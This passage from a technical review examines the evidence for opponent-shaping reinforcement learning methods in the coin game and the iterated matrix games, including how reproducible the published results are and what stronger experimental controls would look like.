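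That is a large difference, but the criteria are lenient. On the smallest grid, the self-play threshold is 0.1 per step, less than a third of what constant cooperators earn. The weakest criterion allows a score as low as −1.2 against always-defect. A constant cooperator earns −0.31 per step, or −0.62 on the same scale, so unconditional cooperation would pass. The comparison also kept POLA's and M-FOS's published settings at every grid size, while LOQA used a larger batch than in its main 3 × 3 matches. Tuning the older methods for each grid might narrow the gap.

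### Influence on another learner

Only M-FOS provides direct evidence for the third claim. Lu and colleagues paired it with a naive learner that used PPO, a standard policy-gradient method that limits how much the policy changes in each update. M-FOS had no access to the learner's parameters. After each episode, a second network processed the games just played and produced a signal that adjusted M-FOS's behaviour in the next episode. Each row of the table gives the score of the player it names.

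| | Against M-FOS | Against PPO |
|---|---|---|
| M-FOS | 20.56 | 44.26 |
| PPO | −24.62 | 4.25 |

Over successive episodes against M-FOS, the PPO learner became more likely to collect coins of its own colour and leave M-FOS's coins alone. M-FOS did not do the same. If the scores are plain totals, the learner's score of −24.62 means that M-FOS took at least 12 of the learner's coins per series, because the learner loses 2 points for each coin taken.

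The learner thus became more cooperative but scored far less than the 4.25 it earned against another PPO learner. The pair's joint score was 19.64, more than the 8.5 of two PPO learners but less than half the 41.12 of two M-FOS agents. An experimenter who looked only at the learner's own-coin share would see growing cooperation and miss the exploitation.

The self-play score of 20.56 supports the claim about joint return, but it doesn't show reciprocity, since Lu and colleagues report no tests against scripted partners in this game. The evidence for influence would be stronger if they had also reported a run of the PPO learner against a frozen M-FOS policy.

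## Why the coin game is weak evidence

Researchers use the coin game to show that shaping still works when players have to move around a grid and act over many steps. The scores are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because an agent can score well for reasons that have little to do with shaping or reciprocity. It may reach the coins first, or face a learner that never learns to play well.

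### What the own-coin share hides

Three pairs of players could all have an own-coin share of 100%, meaning that they take only coins of their own colour, and still play very differently. The players in one pair would retaliate if another player took their coins, and those in the second would never retaliate. Those in the third move so badly that they collect one coin in a whole episode.

The share of a player's coins that are its own colour also strays from 50% by chance. Lee and colleagues found this when they checked Reciprocator, one of the entrants in their tournament, by pairing it with a naive learner in four runs. They decided beforehand that Reciprocator would pass if the learner's share reached 52% in at least three runs and averaged at least 56%, and if the share stayed at or below 52% in control runs between two naive learners.

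The learner averaged 61.7% and exceeded the 52% threshold in all four runs. But one of the two control runs, which had no Reciprocator in the game, also exceeded it at 53.1%, while the other reached 47.3%. Lee and colleagues therefore called the check uninformative. Reciprocator may still have had an effect, since 61.7% is well above both controls. However, two control runs can't show how far naive pairs usually deviate from 50%, and the threshold is only two points above chance, so a small deviation is enough to pass it.

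Testing agents against scripted partners is the best way to resolve the ambiguity in the share of collected coins that match an agent's own color. POLA, Best Response Shaping and LOQA were all tested against a constant defector as well as against agents trained with the same method, so their results are better evidence than LOLA's original 80% share.

### LOLA's record in the game

Another problem with the 80% share is that Zhao and colleagues consider the original results irreproducible because of bugs in the coin game code, including a rule that gave every tie to red. They say their own program corrects these bugs, and they found that their LOLA agents learned to defect.

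The tie rule alone cannot explain why 80% of the coins LOLA's agents collected matched their own colour. If players ignore colour, half the coins they collect match on average, whoever wins the ties, so LOLA's agents must have treated the two colours differently. But the bug in the tie rule makes their behaviour harder to interpret, because the game may not have been a dilemma for the red player.

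Lu and colleagues left LOLA out of their coin game experiments for a different reason. They write that two gradient methods, Meta-MAPG and LOLA-DiCE, had failed to achieve significant results in a simplified version of the game with a fully cooperative reward. LOLA-DiCE combines LOLA with a technique for estimating second derivatives from sampled games. Lu and colleagues cite *Model-Based Opponent Modeling* (2021), in which Yu and colleagues propose a rival method, MBOM. An MBOM agent uses a learned model of the environment to simulate how its opponent might respond to it, then mixes the simulated opponents according to how closely each matches the real opponent's behaviour.

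A fully cooperative reward changes what failure means. If both players receive the same return V, a naive learner already climbs the return that both of them care about, and neither gains by defecting. LOLA's shaping term becomes

δη (∇₂V)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V = ½ δη ∇₁|∇₂V|²

which moves player 1 towards policies that give player 2 a steeper gradient to climb. This might speed up learning or steer the players towards a different solution, but there is no temptation for it to overcome. An agent that fails in such a game is probably having trouble learning to collect coins, perhaps because its gradient estimates are too noisy.

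The result is therefore evidence against those implementations, but only weak evidence about whether shaping can resolve the coin game's dilemma. Zhao and colleagues later used the same estimator with POLA, which learned to cooperate in the real game, so noise in the estimates can be overcome.

The omission still weakens the case for M-FOS, since the only other learner in Lu and colleagues' coin game results is PPO. Lee and colleagues' 2026 tournament did not supply the missing comparison, because it included LOLA and POLA only in the four matrix games. It used versions that calculate returns exactly, which is impossible for neural networks playing the coin game.

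### Winning without memory

Khan, Willi and colleagues (2024) make the most direct criticism of the game in *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games*. They introduced SHAPER, a single recurrent network that carries its memory from one episode to the next. It can respond to what its partner did a few steps ago and to how the partner has changed over many episodes. They compared it with the Good Shepherd, an earlier method whose network has no memory and sees only the current grid.

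Each shaping agent trained against naive learners. Khan and colleagues then froze its network and tested it against new naive learners. The table shows average points per episode, with the tested agent's score first. The last two columns cover the games that Khan and colleagues propose instead of the coin game. The M-FOS results are for the version trained with evolution strategies, which did better than the version trained with PPO.

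| Agent | Coin game | Prisoner's dilemma "in the Matrix" | Matching pennies "in the Matrix" |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAPER | 4.63 / −3.35 | 22.44 / 21.49 | 0.14 / −0.14 |
| M-FOS | 3.13 / 2.27 | 15.49 / 23.88 | 0.11 / −0.11 |
| Good Shepherd | 5.44 / −4.17 | 16.16 / 24.35 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| Trained naive learner, fixed | 0.70 / −0.30 | 6.33 / 6.96 | −0.17 / 0.17 |
| Two naive learners, trained together | 0.47 / 0.26 | 5.56 / 5.56 | −0.10 / 0.10 |

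The agent without memory earned the most in the coin game. This is surprising if success there depends on reciprocity, because an agent that cannot remember a theft should not be able to punish it.

Khan and colleagues attribute this to the current grid, which often shows what the players have just done. For example, if both players and a coin are on the same cell, the players have almost certainly just taken a coin together, and a new one has appeared there. One of them must have taken the other's coin. A network without memory can therefore respond to the theft using only the current grid.

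This clue can't explain much by itself, since a new coin lands on the old coin's cell only one time in nine. Other arrangements of players and coins may give subtler hints. How much they reveal depends on the version of the game. In the one-coin version that Zhao and colleagues used, colours alternate, so a player can always infer the colour of the last coin but not who took it.

A simpler explanation also fits the scores: exploiting this learner takes no memory. After Khan and colleagues let the learners continue for 5,000 episodes, the Good Shepherd was earning 5.38 per episode and the learner was still losing 3.31. The Good Shepherd neither remembers nor updates, so it had exploited the learner with a single fixed policy.

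The same objection applied to the results against naive learners in chicken, where a player who always goes straight does as well as a shaping agent. It also weakens the evidence from M-FOS's win over PPO. M-FOS could have won by adapting to the learner, as Lu and colleagues intended, or by using a policy that would have worked without adapting.

### How SHAPER treated the learner

Khan and colleagues also analysed SHAPER's behaviour by classifying every moment of play according to the last coin each player had taken: its own colour, the other player's colour, or none yet in that episode. This gives the five situations of the iterated prisoner's dilemma, plus extra ones for the start of an episode, when only one player may have collected a coin.

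When neither player had yet taken a coin, SHAPER's first coin was its own colour 15% of the time. This rose to 25% when the learner had already taken a coin of the learner's own colour. Khan and colleagues interpret this as SHAPER testing whether the learner can be exploited, then cooperating somewhat with a learner that cooperates.

Over the episodes, the players spent more time in the state where SHAPER had last taken the learner's coin and the learner had last taken its own. In that state, SHAPER took its own colour next about 25% of the time. Khan and colleagues suggest that taking its own colour occasionally keeps the other agent from learning that cooperation is never rewarded.

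The difference between 15% and 25% is evidence that SHAPER's behaviour depends on the learner's. But this is far from reciprocity, because even after the learner had cooperated, SHAPER took the learner's coin three times out of four, while a player who ignored colour would take it half the time.

Both colours of coin give the collector 1 point, so SHAPER's preference for the learner's coins needs explaining. SHAPER may take them to shape the learner. It may also take them first because the learner will soon collect the coins it is chasing, while those it ignores will still be there later. The visit frequencies are consistent with both explanations. An experimenter could separate them by pairing SHAPER with a scripted partner that takes only its own coins and never learns. The preference should persist there if it comes purely from timing, but would serve no purpose if its function is to change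 the learner.

SHAPER's result looks less impressive when its learner's returns are included. Together they earned 1.28 points per episode, compared with 5.40 for M-FOS and its learner. Of the three shaping agents, M-FOS was the only one whose learner came out ahead in the coin game, but its own score was the lowest.

### Learners that never get to learn

A skilled player can also win by preventing a beginner from learning. Khan and colleagues found that experienced agents often picked up the coins before a new learner could reach them. The learner then received too little reward to improve, so its poor results were due more to lack of practice than to shaping.

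They fixed this by showing each player a view of the grid centred on itself, instead of the usual fixed grid that players move across. This makes it easier to learn how to reach a coin. They then checked that a new learner could collect about as many coins as competent opponents, which included both trained agents and scripted players that chased coins.

The fixed naive learner in the table serves as a further control. It had as much practice at collecting coins as an ordinary learner gets, but no training in influencing other players. It earned only 0.70 per episode against a new learner, far below SHAPER's 4.63. Ordinary experience therefore does not explain the scores of SHAPER and the Good Shepherd in this version of the game. Training against learners gave them some further advantage, although the Good Shepherd's result shows that the advantage did not require memory.

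### The replacement games

Khan and colleagues' replacement games put matrix games on an 8 × 8 grid. Players see only part of the grid and pick up two kinds of coin, "cooperate" and "defect". When one player hits another with a beam, and both have collected at least one coin, they play a round of the matrix game. A player's probability of cooperating is the share of its coins that are cooperate coins, so a player with one cooperate coin and three defect coins cooperates 25% of the time. Both players then see each other's coins for five steps before they restart in new places.

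These games are harder, with about 30 times as many states as earlier test environments. They also separate the actions that prepare for cooperation from the moment when cooperation affects the rewards, so a player has to commit to a mix of coins before it knows what its partner is holding.

The version based on matching pennies does test memory. The Good Shepherd scored 0.00 in it, as expected of a fixed policy against a learner that can adapt to it, while SHAPER and M-FOS scored slightly above zero.

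The version based on the prisoner's dilemma separates the agents less clearly. SHAPER did best, but the Good Shepherd scored 16.16 to M-FOS's 15.49, and both did far better than naive learners, so an agent without memory can still shape a naive learner in this game. The shaping also relied on controlling the coins. In the early episodes SHAPER picked up nearly all of them, especially the defect coins, leaving the learner little but cooperate coins to collect.

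The Good Shepherd's weakness appeared when it played a copy of itself. In the prisoner's dilemma version, both copies earned nothing, while two copies of SHAPER earned 16.48 each and two copies of M-FOS earned 16.25 each. Changing the opponent did more to expose this weakness than changing the game, and an experimenter can also change the opponent in the original coin game.

### A tournament without cooperation

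Lee and colleagues' 2026 tournament used a coin game with one coin of each colour on a 3 × 3 grid. The edges wrap around, and a player can move in four directions or stay still. An episode has 16 steps, of which 15 earn rewards, and each pairing lasted 16 episodes. Each row of the table shows the reward per step earned by the method named in that row.

| | SHAPER | M-FOS | DUOS | PPO | Reciprocator | Mean |
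|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAPER | – | 0.032 | 0.127 | 0.534 | 0.643 | 0.334 |
| M-FOS | −0.298 | – | 0.097 | 0.411 | 0.567 | 0.194 |
| DUOS | −0.373 | −0.119 | – | 0.230 | 0.454 | 0.048 |
| PPO | −0.754 | −0.447 | −0.216 | – | 0.259 | −0.289 |
| Reciprocator | −0.865 | −0.618 | −0.482 | −0.272 | – | −0.559 |

Adding the two scores in each pairing shows that nobody cooperated. Two players who ignored colour would average a joint return of zero, and nine of the ten pairings did slightly worse than that. The exception was DUOS with PPO, which together earned 0.014 per step.

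A negative total means that the players took more of each other's coins than of their own. In the usual prisoner's dilemma, a player can always secure at least the mutual-defection payoff by defecting. In the coin game, the equivalent payoff of zero isn't guaranteed, because a player can target its partner's coins. If both players do this, each gains 1 for every coin it takes and loses 2 for every coin its partner takes. The terms "cooperate" and "defect" don't cover this third kind of behaviour, and a scripted defector that walks to the nearest coin of either colour doesn't reproduce it.

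Because the methods cooperated so little, the ranking mostly reflects which ones took more from the others. In every pairing, the higher-ranked method earned more than the lower-ranked one. In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, DUOS ranked first even though it earned less than its opponent in most pairings.

DUOS's third place also shows that a method can do respectably in the coin game without shaping anyone. Its rule adjusts REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method that makes an action more likely when the return that follows is better than expected. The rule assigns a multiplier between −1 and 1 to each of nine situations, defined by the last coin each player took. A multiplier of 1 leaves the REINFORCE step unchanged, 0 cancels it, and a negative one reverses it. A shaping rule could, for example, cancel the step for a theft that followed the partner's cooperation. But after training,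 all nine multipliers lay between 0.99 and 1.00, so the rule was effectively plain REINFORCE.

Lee and colleagues suspect that this form of rule is too limited for shaping. Whatever the cause, DUOS doesn't shape its opponents, and neither does PPO, so DUOS's lead over PPO must come from ordinary differences such as how quickly each learns to reach coins. DUOS also finished above Reciprocator, but Reciprocator's own paper reports that its effect takes about 25 episodes to appear, and each pairing lasted only 16. Without Reciprocator, the other four methods keep their order, but DUOS's mean falls from 0.048 to −0.087.

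Two shaping methods, SHAPER and M-FOS, took the top places, but they were also the only entrants that started with trained policies. DUOS had a trained update rule, but like PPO and Reciprocator, it started every pairing with a new policy and had to learn how to collect coins, which SHAPER and M-FOS could already do. PPO lost 0.754 per step against SHAPER, so SHAPER must have taken at least one of PPO's coins every 2.7 steps on average.

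The tournament should have included a trained naive learner, like the one Khan and colleagues used, to measure how much of SHAPER's advantage came from prior training. In their experiment, prior training alone helped little, which counts in SHAPER's favour. But their learner trained under different conditions, so the tournament needs its own control.

### How far the scores fall below the maximum

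DUOS scored highest of the entrants in self-play, earning 0.014 per step. To judge that score, we need to know the most that two perfectly cooperative players could earn. Lee and colleagues do not give this maximum, but we can calculate it from their rules.

After a player takes its own coin, a new one appears on any of the nine cells with equal probability. If it appears under the player, staying put collects it in one step. Because the edges wrap around, four other cells are one step away and the remaining four are two steps away. The average number of steps per coin is therefore

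(1 × 1 + 4 × 1 + 4 × 2) / 9 = 13/9

and a player who wastes no time collects 9/13, or about 0.69, of its own coins per step. Over an episode of 15 paid steps, the exact figure is 0.686.

No pair can average more than 0.69 per player. Taking a partner's coin gives the collector 1 point and takes 2 from the partner, and the partner's next coin is, on average, no closer than the one it was walking towards. The real maximum is slightly lower because the two coins sometimes share a cell, where a player can't take one without the other. A single player can earn more than 0.69, but only at its partner's expense.

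| Self-play result | Reward per step | Share of 0.69 |
|---|---|---|
| DUOS, tournament version | 0.014 | 2% |
| M-FOS, trained for self-play | 0.073 | 11% |
| DUOS, trained for self-play | 0.075 | 11% |

These percentages are calculated from the published scores. The winner's score of 0.014 is close to zero, which is what two players would get by wandering at random. If each player picked up a coin every other step, that score would correspond to an own-coin share of 51.4%.

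Lee and colleagues report self-play scores both in points per step and on a scale from 0 to 1 for the two versions trained for self-play, but only on the 0 to 1 scale for the other entrants. The two versions' scores can be used to convert the rest approximately, which gives about −0.01 points per step for PPO, −0.04 for M-FOS and −0.22 for SHAPER. DUOS's lead over ordinary PPO was therefore about a third of a point in an episode where each player could have earned ten. Their normalised scores of 1.000 and 0.900 are accurate, but don't show that both pairs failed to cooperate.

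Learning time accounts for part of the shortfall, because the scores average all 16 episodes and DUOS starts each series with a random policy. The version trained for self-play earned almost nothing in the first few episodes and overtook M-FOS only after the tenth. But even if it had earned nothing in the first ten, its average over the last six would have been 0.20, less than a third of the maximum.

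Insufficient training is a less plausible explanation for M-FOS's poor result, because M-FOS was already trained at the start and its reward stayed roughly constant. Its average reward of 0.073 per step combines two runs that earned about 0.12 and 0.11 with a failed run that earned about −0.01.

The original M-FOS result looks similar on this scale. Lee and colleagues treat the scores that Lu and colleagues published as totals over the 240 steps that count toward the score, so the self-play score of 20.56 is 0.086 per step. That version of the game had four actions and no option to stay, so a player whose coin reappeared underneath it had to step off and back, which raised the average to 14/9 steps per coin. If that grid also held one coin of each colour, the maximum was 9/14, or 0.64, per step, and two M-FOS agents scored about 13% of it. Lu and colleagues describe this as good performance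 in self-play, which is fair only in comparison with PPO.

Shaping methods can score well in the coin game. In the one-coin version, Best Response Shaping nearly matched two constant cooperators, and LOQA and POLA earned most of what such a pair earns. Those agents had far more than 15 updates to learn from. The tournament is therefore weak evidence about what shaping methods can eventually achieve, though it is better evidence about how they perform with little time.

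### What a stronger test would include

An experimenter could keep the coin game and fix most of these problems with better controls and fuller reporting. The most useful numbers are the four pickup rates: how often each player takes its own coins and how often it takes the other's. If player 1 takes a of its own coins and b of player 2's per step, and player 2 takes d of player 1's, then player 1's reward is

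a + b − 2d

The four rates give both players' returns and own-coin shares, and they show whether players hardly move. The experimenter should also report what scripted players earn in the same program. Three pairs are useful references. In the two-coin game with five actions, two players who take only their own coins earn close to 0.69 per step, two who take the nearest coin earn about zero, and two who take only each other's coins earn as little as −0.69.

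A test of reciprocity has to be more specific than pairing the agent with a partner who always defects. The experimenter could script a partner to take only its own coins, apart from a single theft, and then run a second set of games from the same positions without the theft. Retaliation is measured by how many more of the partner's coins the agent takes after the theft than in the games without it. The partner gains 1 point from the theft and loses 2 for each coin the agent takes in return, so retaliation deters a selfish partner only if one theft provokes more than about 0.5 extra thefts on average. That figure ignores discounting and the time spent walking.

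A small rule change would also make retaliation depend on memory. After each pickup, the program could move both players to random cells, so that an agent could no longer guess from their positions who had taken the coin. Each agent would then play twice, once normally and once with its memory erased at every step. An agent that truly retaliates should do so only in the normal run.

To attribute a result to shaping, the experimenter still needs to compare the agent with a frozen copy and with a version that lacks the shaping term. If the method has no such term, an ordinary learner with the same amount of training can replace the second control. The coin game also needs a run with a trained naive learner in the agent's place, to measure how much a head start helps.

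The learner must also be capable of learning, so before the main experiment it should be able to collect a normal number of coins against an experienced opponent that isn't designed to influence it. Each pairing should run until the pickup rates stop changing, which for a method like Reciprocator takes well over 25 episodes.

The threshold for success should come from the controls. With 20 runs between naive learners, the experimenter can set the threshold at the highest own-coin share among them. Another naive pair would then exceed it by chance about once in 21 tries.

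## Reproducing published results

Setting a threshold before the runs start is just as useful for checking someone else's result. Lee and colleagues did this for each method they wanted to include in their 2026 tournament, testing their version against the original paper before letting it play. The table lists their main checks in the matrix games.

| Method | Required or published result | Result obtained | Verdict |
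|---|---|---|---|
| LOLA, exact gradients | published −1.06, naive −1.98 (no bar set) | −1.04, naive −1.98 | match |
| Outer POLA | published results and released code (no bar set) | same results, within 10⁻⁹ of the code | match |
| M-FOS against a naive learner | −0.51 ± 0.1, naive −2.14 ± 0.2 | −0.476 and −0.474, naive −2.174 and −2.176 | pass |
| Reciprocator, published formula | 5 of 8 seeds | 0 of 8 | fail |
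| Reciprocator, released code | 5 of 8 seeds | 8 of 8 | pass |
| LOQA, settings in the paper | 2 of 3 seeds | 1 of 3 | fail |
| LOQA, settings in the code | 2 of 3 seeds | 0 of 3 | fail |
| Advantage Alignment, rebuilt | bars on the final policy | 0 of 6 | fail |
| SHAPER, shorter matches | mean of 3.15 | 2.97 | fail |
| COALA-PG, naive opponents only | return of 0.40 | 1.38 and 1.40 | pass |
| COALA-PG, mixed group | recovery of 0.5 | 0.035 | fail |

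### Writing the pass rule

A rule for deciding whether a result has been reproduced needs to specify a quantity, a tolerance and a number of runs. The rule for M-FOS in the prisoner's dilemma specified all three and covered the learner's return as well as the agent's. In both runs, both returns came within 0.04 of their targets. The rule for M-FOS in chicken was much weaker. It required only that M-FOS outscore the naive learner, so a program that always goes straight would have passed.

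Lee and colleagues set no threshold for a successful reproduction of LOLA, but their result would have met any reasonable one. It differs from the published mean of −1.06 by 0.02, which is less than that mean's standard error of about 0.03 (50 runs with a standard deviation of 0.19). Foerster and colleagues' own results for two LOLA agents also differ by 0.02, at −1.06 in one experiment and −1.04 in another.

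The naive pair in the LOLA check is as important as the LOLA pair. If two naive learners had also scored near −1, the program would probably have contained an error that removed the dilemma, and LOLA's return would not have been evidence that opponent shaping produces cooperation. A naive control can also expose a bad threshold, as it did for Reciprocator in the coin game.

Readers can't use the table to rank the methods by how reproducible they are, because some checks were stricter than others. LOLA runs had to match an average return, while LOQA and Advantage Alignment runs had to reproduce a policy that resembles tit-for-tat. A LOQA run could therefore have matched LOLA's return and still failed.

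A rule for judging whether a reproduction succeeded should also use the original researchers' method of choosing which runs to report. In *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) report a score for a game in which seven agents share apple bushes that can die out. They followed a contest's protocol, training with ten random seeds and reporting the best result. Someone who trained with only one seed would usually get a lower score, even with a perfect copy of the method.

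### Matching the payoffs and the units

The first run should use the original payoffs, even if the experimenter is interested in a different version of the game. When a paper gives inconsistent payoffs, the experimenter can sometimes use arithmetic to work out which are right. *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents* (Zhou, Hong and Kao, 2024), which introduced Reciprocator, states in its text that a player in the coin game loses 1 point when the other player takes its coin, but its diagram shows a loss of 2. The paper also states that players who ignore colour average zero, which happens only if the loss is 2, so the diagram must be right.

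Duque and colleagues give the loss as 3. With that loss, two players who ignore colour average −1 each for every four coins. A score of zero would mean mutual greed in the usual game but partial cooperation in this one.

Scores from different papers also have to be converted to a common unit before they can be compared. Duque and colleagues used prisoner's dilemma games of 16 rounds with a discount factor of 0.9, while Aghajohari and colleagues used 50 rounds and 0.96 for LOQA. With the standard payoffs, two players who always cooperate each get a discounted total of −8.1 in the shorter game and −21.8 in the longer one. Dividing each total by the sum of the discount weights, (1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ) for a game of T rounds, gives −1 per round in both games.

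### Running the paper and the code separately

The text of a paper and its released code are two descriptions of one experiment, and they can disagree. Reciprocator is the clearest case. It is an ordinary learner with an extra reward for returning favours and harms. Zhou and colleagues define one player's influence as the change its action makes to the other's expected return, compared with the average over the actions it might have taken. The agent keeps a running balance B of these influences:

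Bₜ = Bₜ₋₁ + (opponent's influence on the agent) − (agent's influence on the opponent)

extra reward = Bₜ₋₁ × (agent's influence on the opponent)

If the opponent has done the agent more good than it has received, B is positive and the agent earns extra by helping. If B is negative, the agent earns extra by doing harm.

None of the eight runs by Lee and colleagues with this formula passed their test of shaping in the prisoner's dilemma, but all eight runs with the released code did. If the choice of version made no difference, the chance that all eight successes among the 16 runs would come from the released code is 1 in 12,870. The method works as programmed, but the formula leaves out or misstates something that matters. Zhou and colleagues had stated in a conference checklist that their paper contained every detail needed to reproduce its main results. Without their released code, the method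 would have looked like a failure. To find the cause, an experimenter could replace parts of the formula version with parts of the released code, one at a time, until the result changes.

The results for LOQA are less clear. One of three runs passed with the settings in the paper, and none of three passed with the settings in the code. If both sets work equally well and only one of the six runs passes, there is a 50% chance that it is a run with the paper's settings, so these counts give no reason to prefer either set.

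The LOQA paper also leaves some doubt about when to stop training. Aghajohari and colleagues give 4,500 iterations in the text and 7,000 in the caption of the figure that shows the policy. They observed that once the agents almost always cooperate, further training makes them less likely to retaliate, so a run could pass at one stopping point and fail at the other. A single run of 7,000 iterations is enough to save the policy at both points.

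When a paper and its code disagree, another number in the paper can sometimes settle which is right. For SHAPER in the prisoner's dilemma, the paper lists a recurrent network with 25 units and 5,000 generations of training, while the configuration files have 16 units and 1,000 generations. Lee and colleagues noticed that the total parameter count given elsewhere in the paper fits a network of 16 units, so they used the values in the files. The parameter count is good evidence of the network's size but not direct evidence of the number of generations. The learning rate that explained the M-FOS shortfall in matching pennies was also correct only in the code.

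### What three or six runs can show

Suppose a method succeeds in a fraction p of runs. The chance that n independent runs all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest success rate that n failures leave open at one-sided 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For three failures this is 63%, and for six it is 39%. A method that works more than half the time could still fail three times in a row. The table gives the corresponding figures for the other counts.

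| Result | Success rates compatible with it |
|---|---|
| 0 of 3 | up to 63% |
| 1 of 3 | up to 86% |
| 0 of 6 | up to 39% |
| 0 of 8 | up to 31% |
| 8 of 8 | 69% or more |

The 39% figure for Advantage Alignment assumes that all six runs had the same chance of success. But Lee and colleagues ran three with one set of payoffs and three with another, so it is safer to consider the two versions separately. Each failed in all three runs, so its success rate could be as high as 63%.

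These limits matter most when the original claim is modest. The LOQA figure shows a single agent's policy, with no number of runs given. One success in three runs supports the claim that LOQA can reach a policy like tit-for-tat, but three runs are too few to show whether it usually does.

The rule can also give the wrong result by chance. A method that succeeds in 80% of runs fails a two-out-of-three rule about 10% of the time, and one that succeeds in 20% of runs passes it about as often. With the five-out-of-eight rule that Lee and colleagues used for Reciprocator, those error rates fall to about 6% and 1%.

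Fourteen failures in a row rule out a success rate above 20% with 95% confidence, and 29 rule out one above 10%. Running that many trials is practical in the prisoner's dilemma. Aghajohari and colleagues report about 15 minutes per LOQA run on one graphics processor, so 29 runs would take a little over seven hours.

Reporting only passes and failures leaves out how close each run came to the target. There are only two M-FOS runs, but their returns are almost identical and close to the target, which is more convincing than two passes reported without returns. For Advantage Alignment, Lee and colleagues report only that none of the six runs passed. The five cooperation probabilities for each run would have shown whether the agents defected throughout or narrowly missed one of the thresholds.

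### Rebuilding a method without its code

Advantage Alignment is a successor to LOQA that avoids differentiating through a model of the opponent. An advantage is how much better an action turns out than the player's average in that situation. Write aₜ and bₜ for the agent's and the opponent's advantages in round t. The agent then learns as usual, but replaces its own advantage with

aₜ + βγ (Σₖ<ₜ γᵗ⁻ᵏ aₖ) bₜ

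where β sets the strength of the shaping. If past rounds have gone well for the agent, the sum is positive and it favours actions that are good for the opponent. If they have gone badly, it favours actions that hurt the opponent. Duque and colleagues report that agents trained this way consistently reached something like tit-for-tat in the prisoner's dilemma, averaged over ten seeds.

Reproducing this took much more guesswork than the other checks. According to Lee and colleagues, the released code covers other games, and the paper does not give its prisoner's dilemma payoffs. They first adapted the released code but did not get the published result, then rebuilt the method on LOQA's program. Three runs used the standard payoffs, and three added 1.5 to every payoff. Adding a constant leaves the players' incentives unchanged, but it can affect learning because an agent's estimates of its future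 reward often start near zero and take time to adjust.

Chance is unlikely to explain the six failures if the original was as consistent as Duque and colleagues say. If all ten of their seeds met the same criteria, the probability of all six failures falling among the rebuilt runs by chance would be 1 in 8,008. Something probably differed between the two experiments, but the counts are not enough to tell whether the cause was the unknown payoffs, an error in the rebuild, a detail missing from the paper or a problem with the original result. This failure is also not independent of LOQA's, because the rebuild used a program whose own result Lee and colleagues had trouble reproducing.

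COALA-PG had no released code, so it had to be reconstructed. The reconstruction passed easily when it trained only against naive learners, and it learned faster than the published curve. It failed in the mixed group, where Meulemans and colleagues had reported cooperation. Its success against naive learners makes a basic error in the learning rule less likely, so the problem may lie in how the group was put together and trained.

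Lee and colleagues also tested one possible cause. Their version updated its network once per iteration, whereas the paper's settings imply eight updates. Switching to eight did not reproduce the mixed-group result. They added this test after seeing the first failure, which is reasonable when looking for a cause, as long as researchers disclose it, as they did.

### Changing the conditions last

After reproducing a method's results in the original setting, the experimenter can change the payoffs, the opponents or the length of play, preferably one at a time. The SHAPER check shows why reproduction should come first. The SHAPER paper reports results only for series of 100 matches with 100 rounds each, but the tournament used 50 matches of 20 rounds.

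Lee and colleagues therefore tested how well SHAPER could adapt to the shorter format. A version trained in the long format scored 3.63 there and 2.67 in the short one. They required a version trained in the short format to recover at least half of the difference, which meant scoring at least 3.15. It averaged 2.97 over three seeds, recovering about 31% of the difference, and one of the three seeds passed. In matching pennies, SHAPER comfortably passed the same kind of check.

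The failure in the prisoner's dilemma helps us judge SHAPER's place in the tournament. It is weak evidence about the published result, because the threshold for passing came from comparing two formats, not from a published score. Shorter matches also give an agent fewer rounds to influence the learner, so some of the loss may be unavoidable.

Matching the published LOLA results is good evidence that the team programmed the basic update correctly, but it does not test the opponent modelling or the different payoffs used in the tournament.

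### When a failure counts against the original

Competent people can fail to reproduce a correct result. *The reliability of replications* (2025) measured how often this happens by having 85 teams recompute one published finding about immigration and policy preferences. Attempts with the original code confirmed the result's direction and statistical significance 95.7% of the time, compared with 89.3% for attempts with only a written description. Attempts matched the result to the second decimal place 76.9% of the time with the code and 48.1% without it. Training two agents from random starting points leaves more room for differences than recomputing a statistic, so failing to reproduce an opponent-shaping result without the code is even weaker evidence against it.

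The strongest refutation of a published result identifies an error in the original and shows that the result disappears when the error is corrected. Zhao and colleagues came closer to this when they found bugs in LOLA's coin game, but they had also changed other parts of the experiment. Nobody has published a comparable diagnosis for LOQA, Advantage Alignment or COALA-PG.

The original researchers may also know something that the paper leaves out, but none of them seems to have replied publicly to the 2026 checks so far. Anyone relying on those checks should look in the code repositories and review discussions, where researchers often post corrections, and ask the original team about missing payoffs or settings. Leaving a badly reproduced rival method out of the comparison is fairer than including it, but it also meant that DUOS, the checking team's own method, never played against LOQA or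 Advantage Alignment.

Later papers that use a method do not necessarily replicate the original experiment. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) applies Advantage Alignment to language models. Even if the method works well there, that cannot establish whether the 2024 results with small recurrent networks are reproducible.

Zhou and colleagues provide a closer check on M-FOS and LOLA because they tested both in the standard prisoner's dilemma. Two LOLA agents averaged −1.09 and two naive learners −1.98, the same figures that Lu and colleagues had published. But Zhou and colleagues adapted their M-FOS code from Lu and colleagues' code, so the results may share more than the rules of the game and should not count as fully independent.

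Their M-FOS agent scored −0.65 against a naive learner, which scored −1.88. Both figures fall outside the tolerances that Lee and colleagues set around the original −0.51 and −2.14, so a method that passes in one laboratory would fail in another. The main finding still holds, because M-FOS scores above the −1 that each player gets from mutual cooperation and the learner scores well below it. The original learner also scored below the −2 it could have secured by always defecting, which this experiment did not reproduce. The scores may differ because the two experiments averaged over different stretches of learning, which an experimenter could check by plotting both players' returns match by match.

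The failed LOQA check would be the easiest to resolve, because Aghajohari and colleagues published their code and the ten random seeds they used (42 to 51). Running those ten seeds first, at both stopping points, would show whether the code still produces the published policy. If it does, running 29 new seeds would show how often they produce it too. If it doesn't, the next step would be to check the software versions and any changes to the code since publication.
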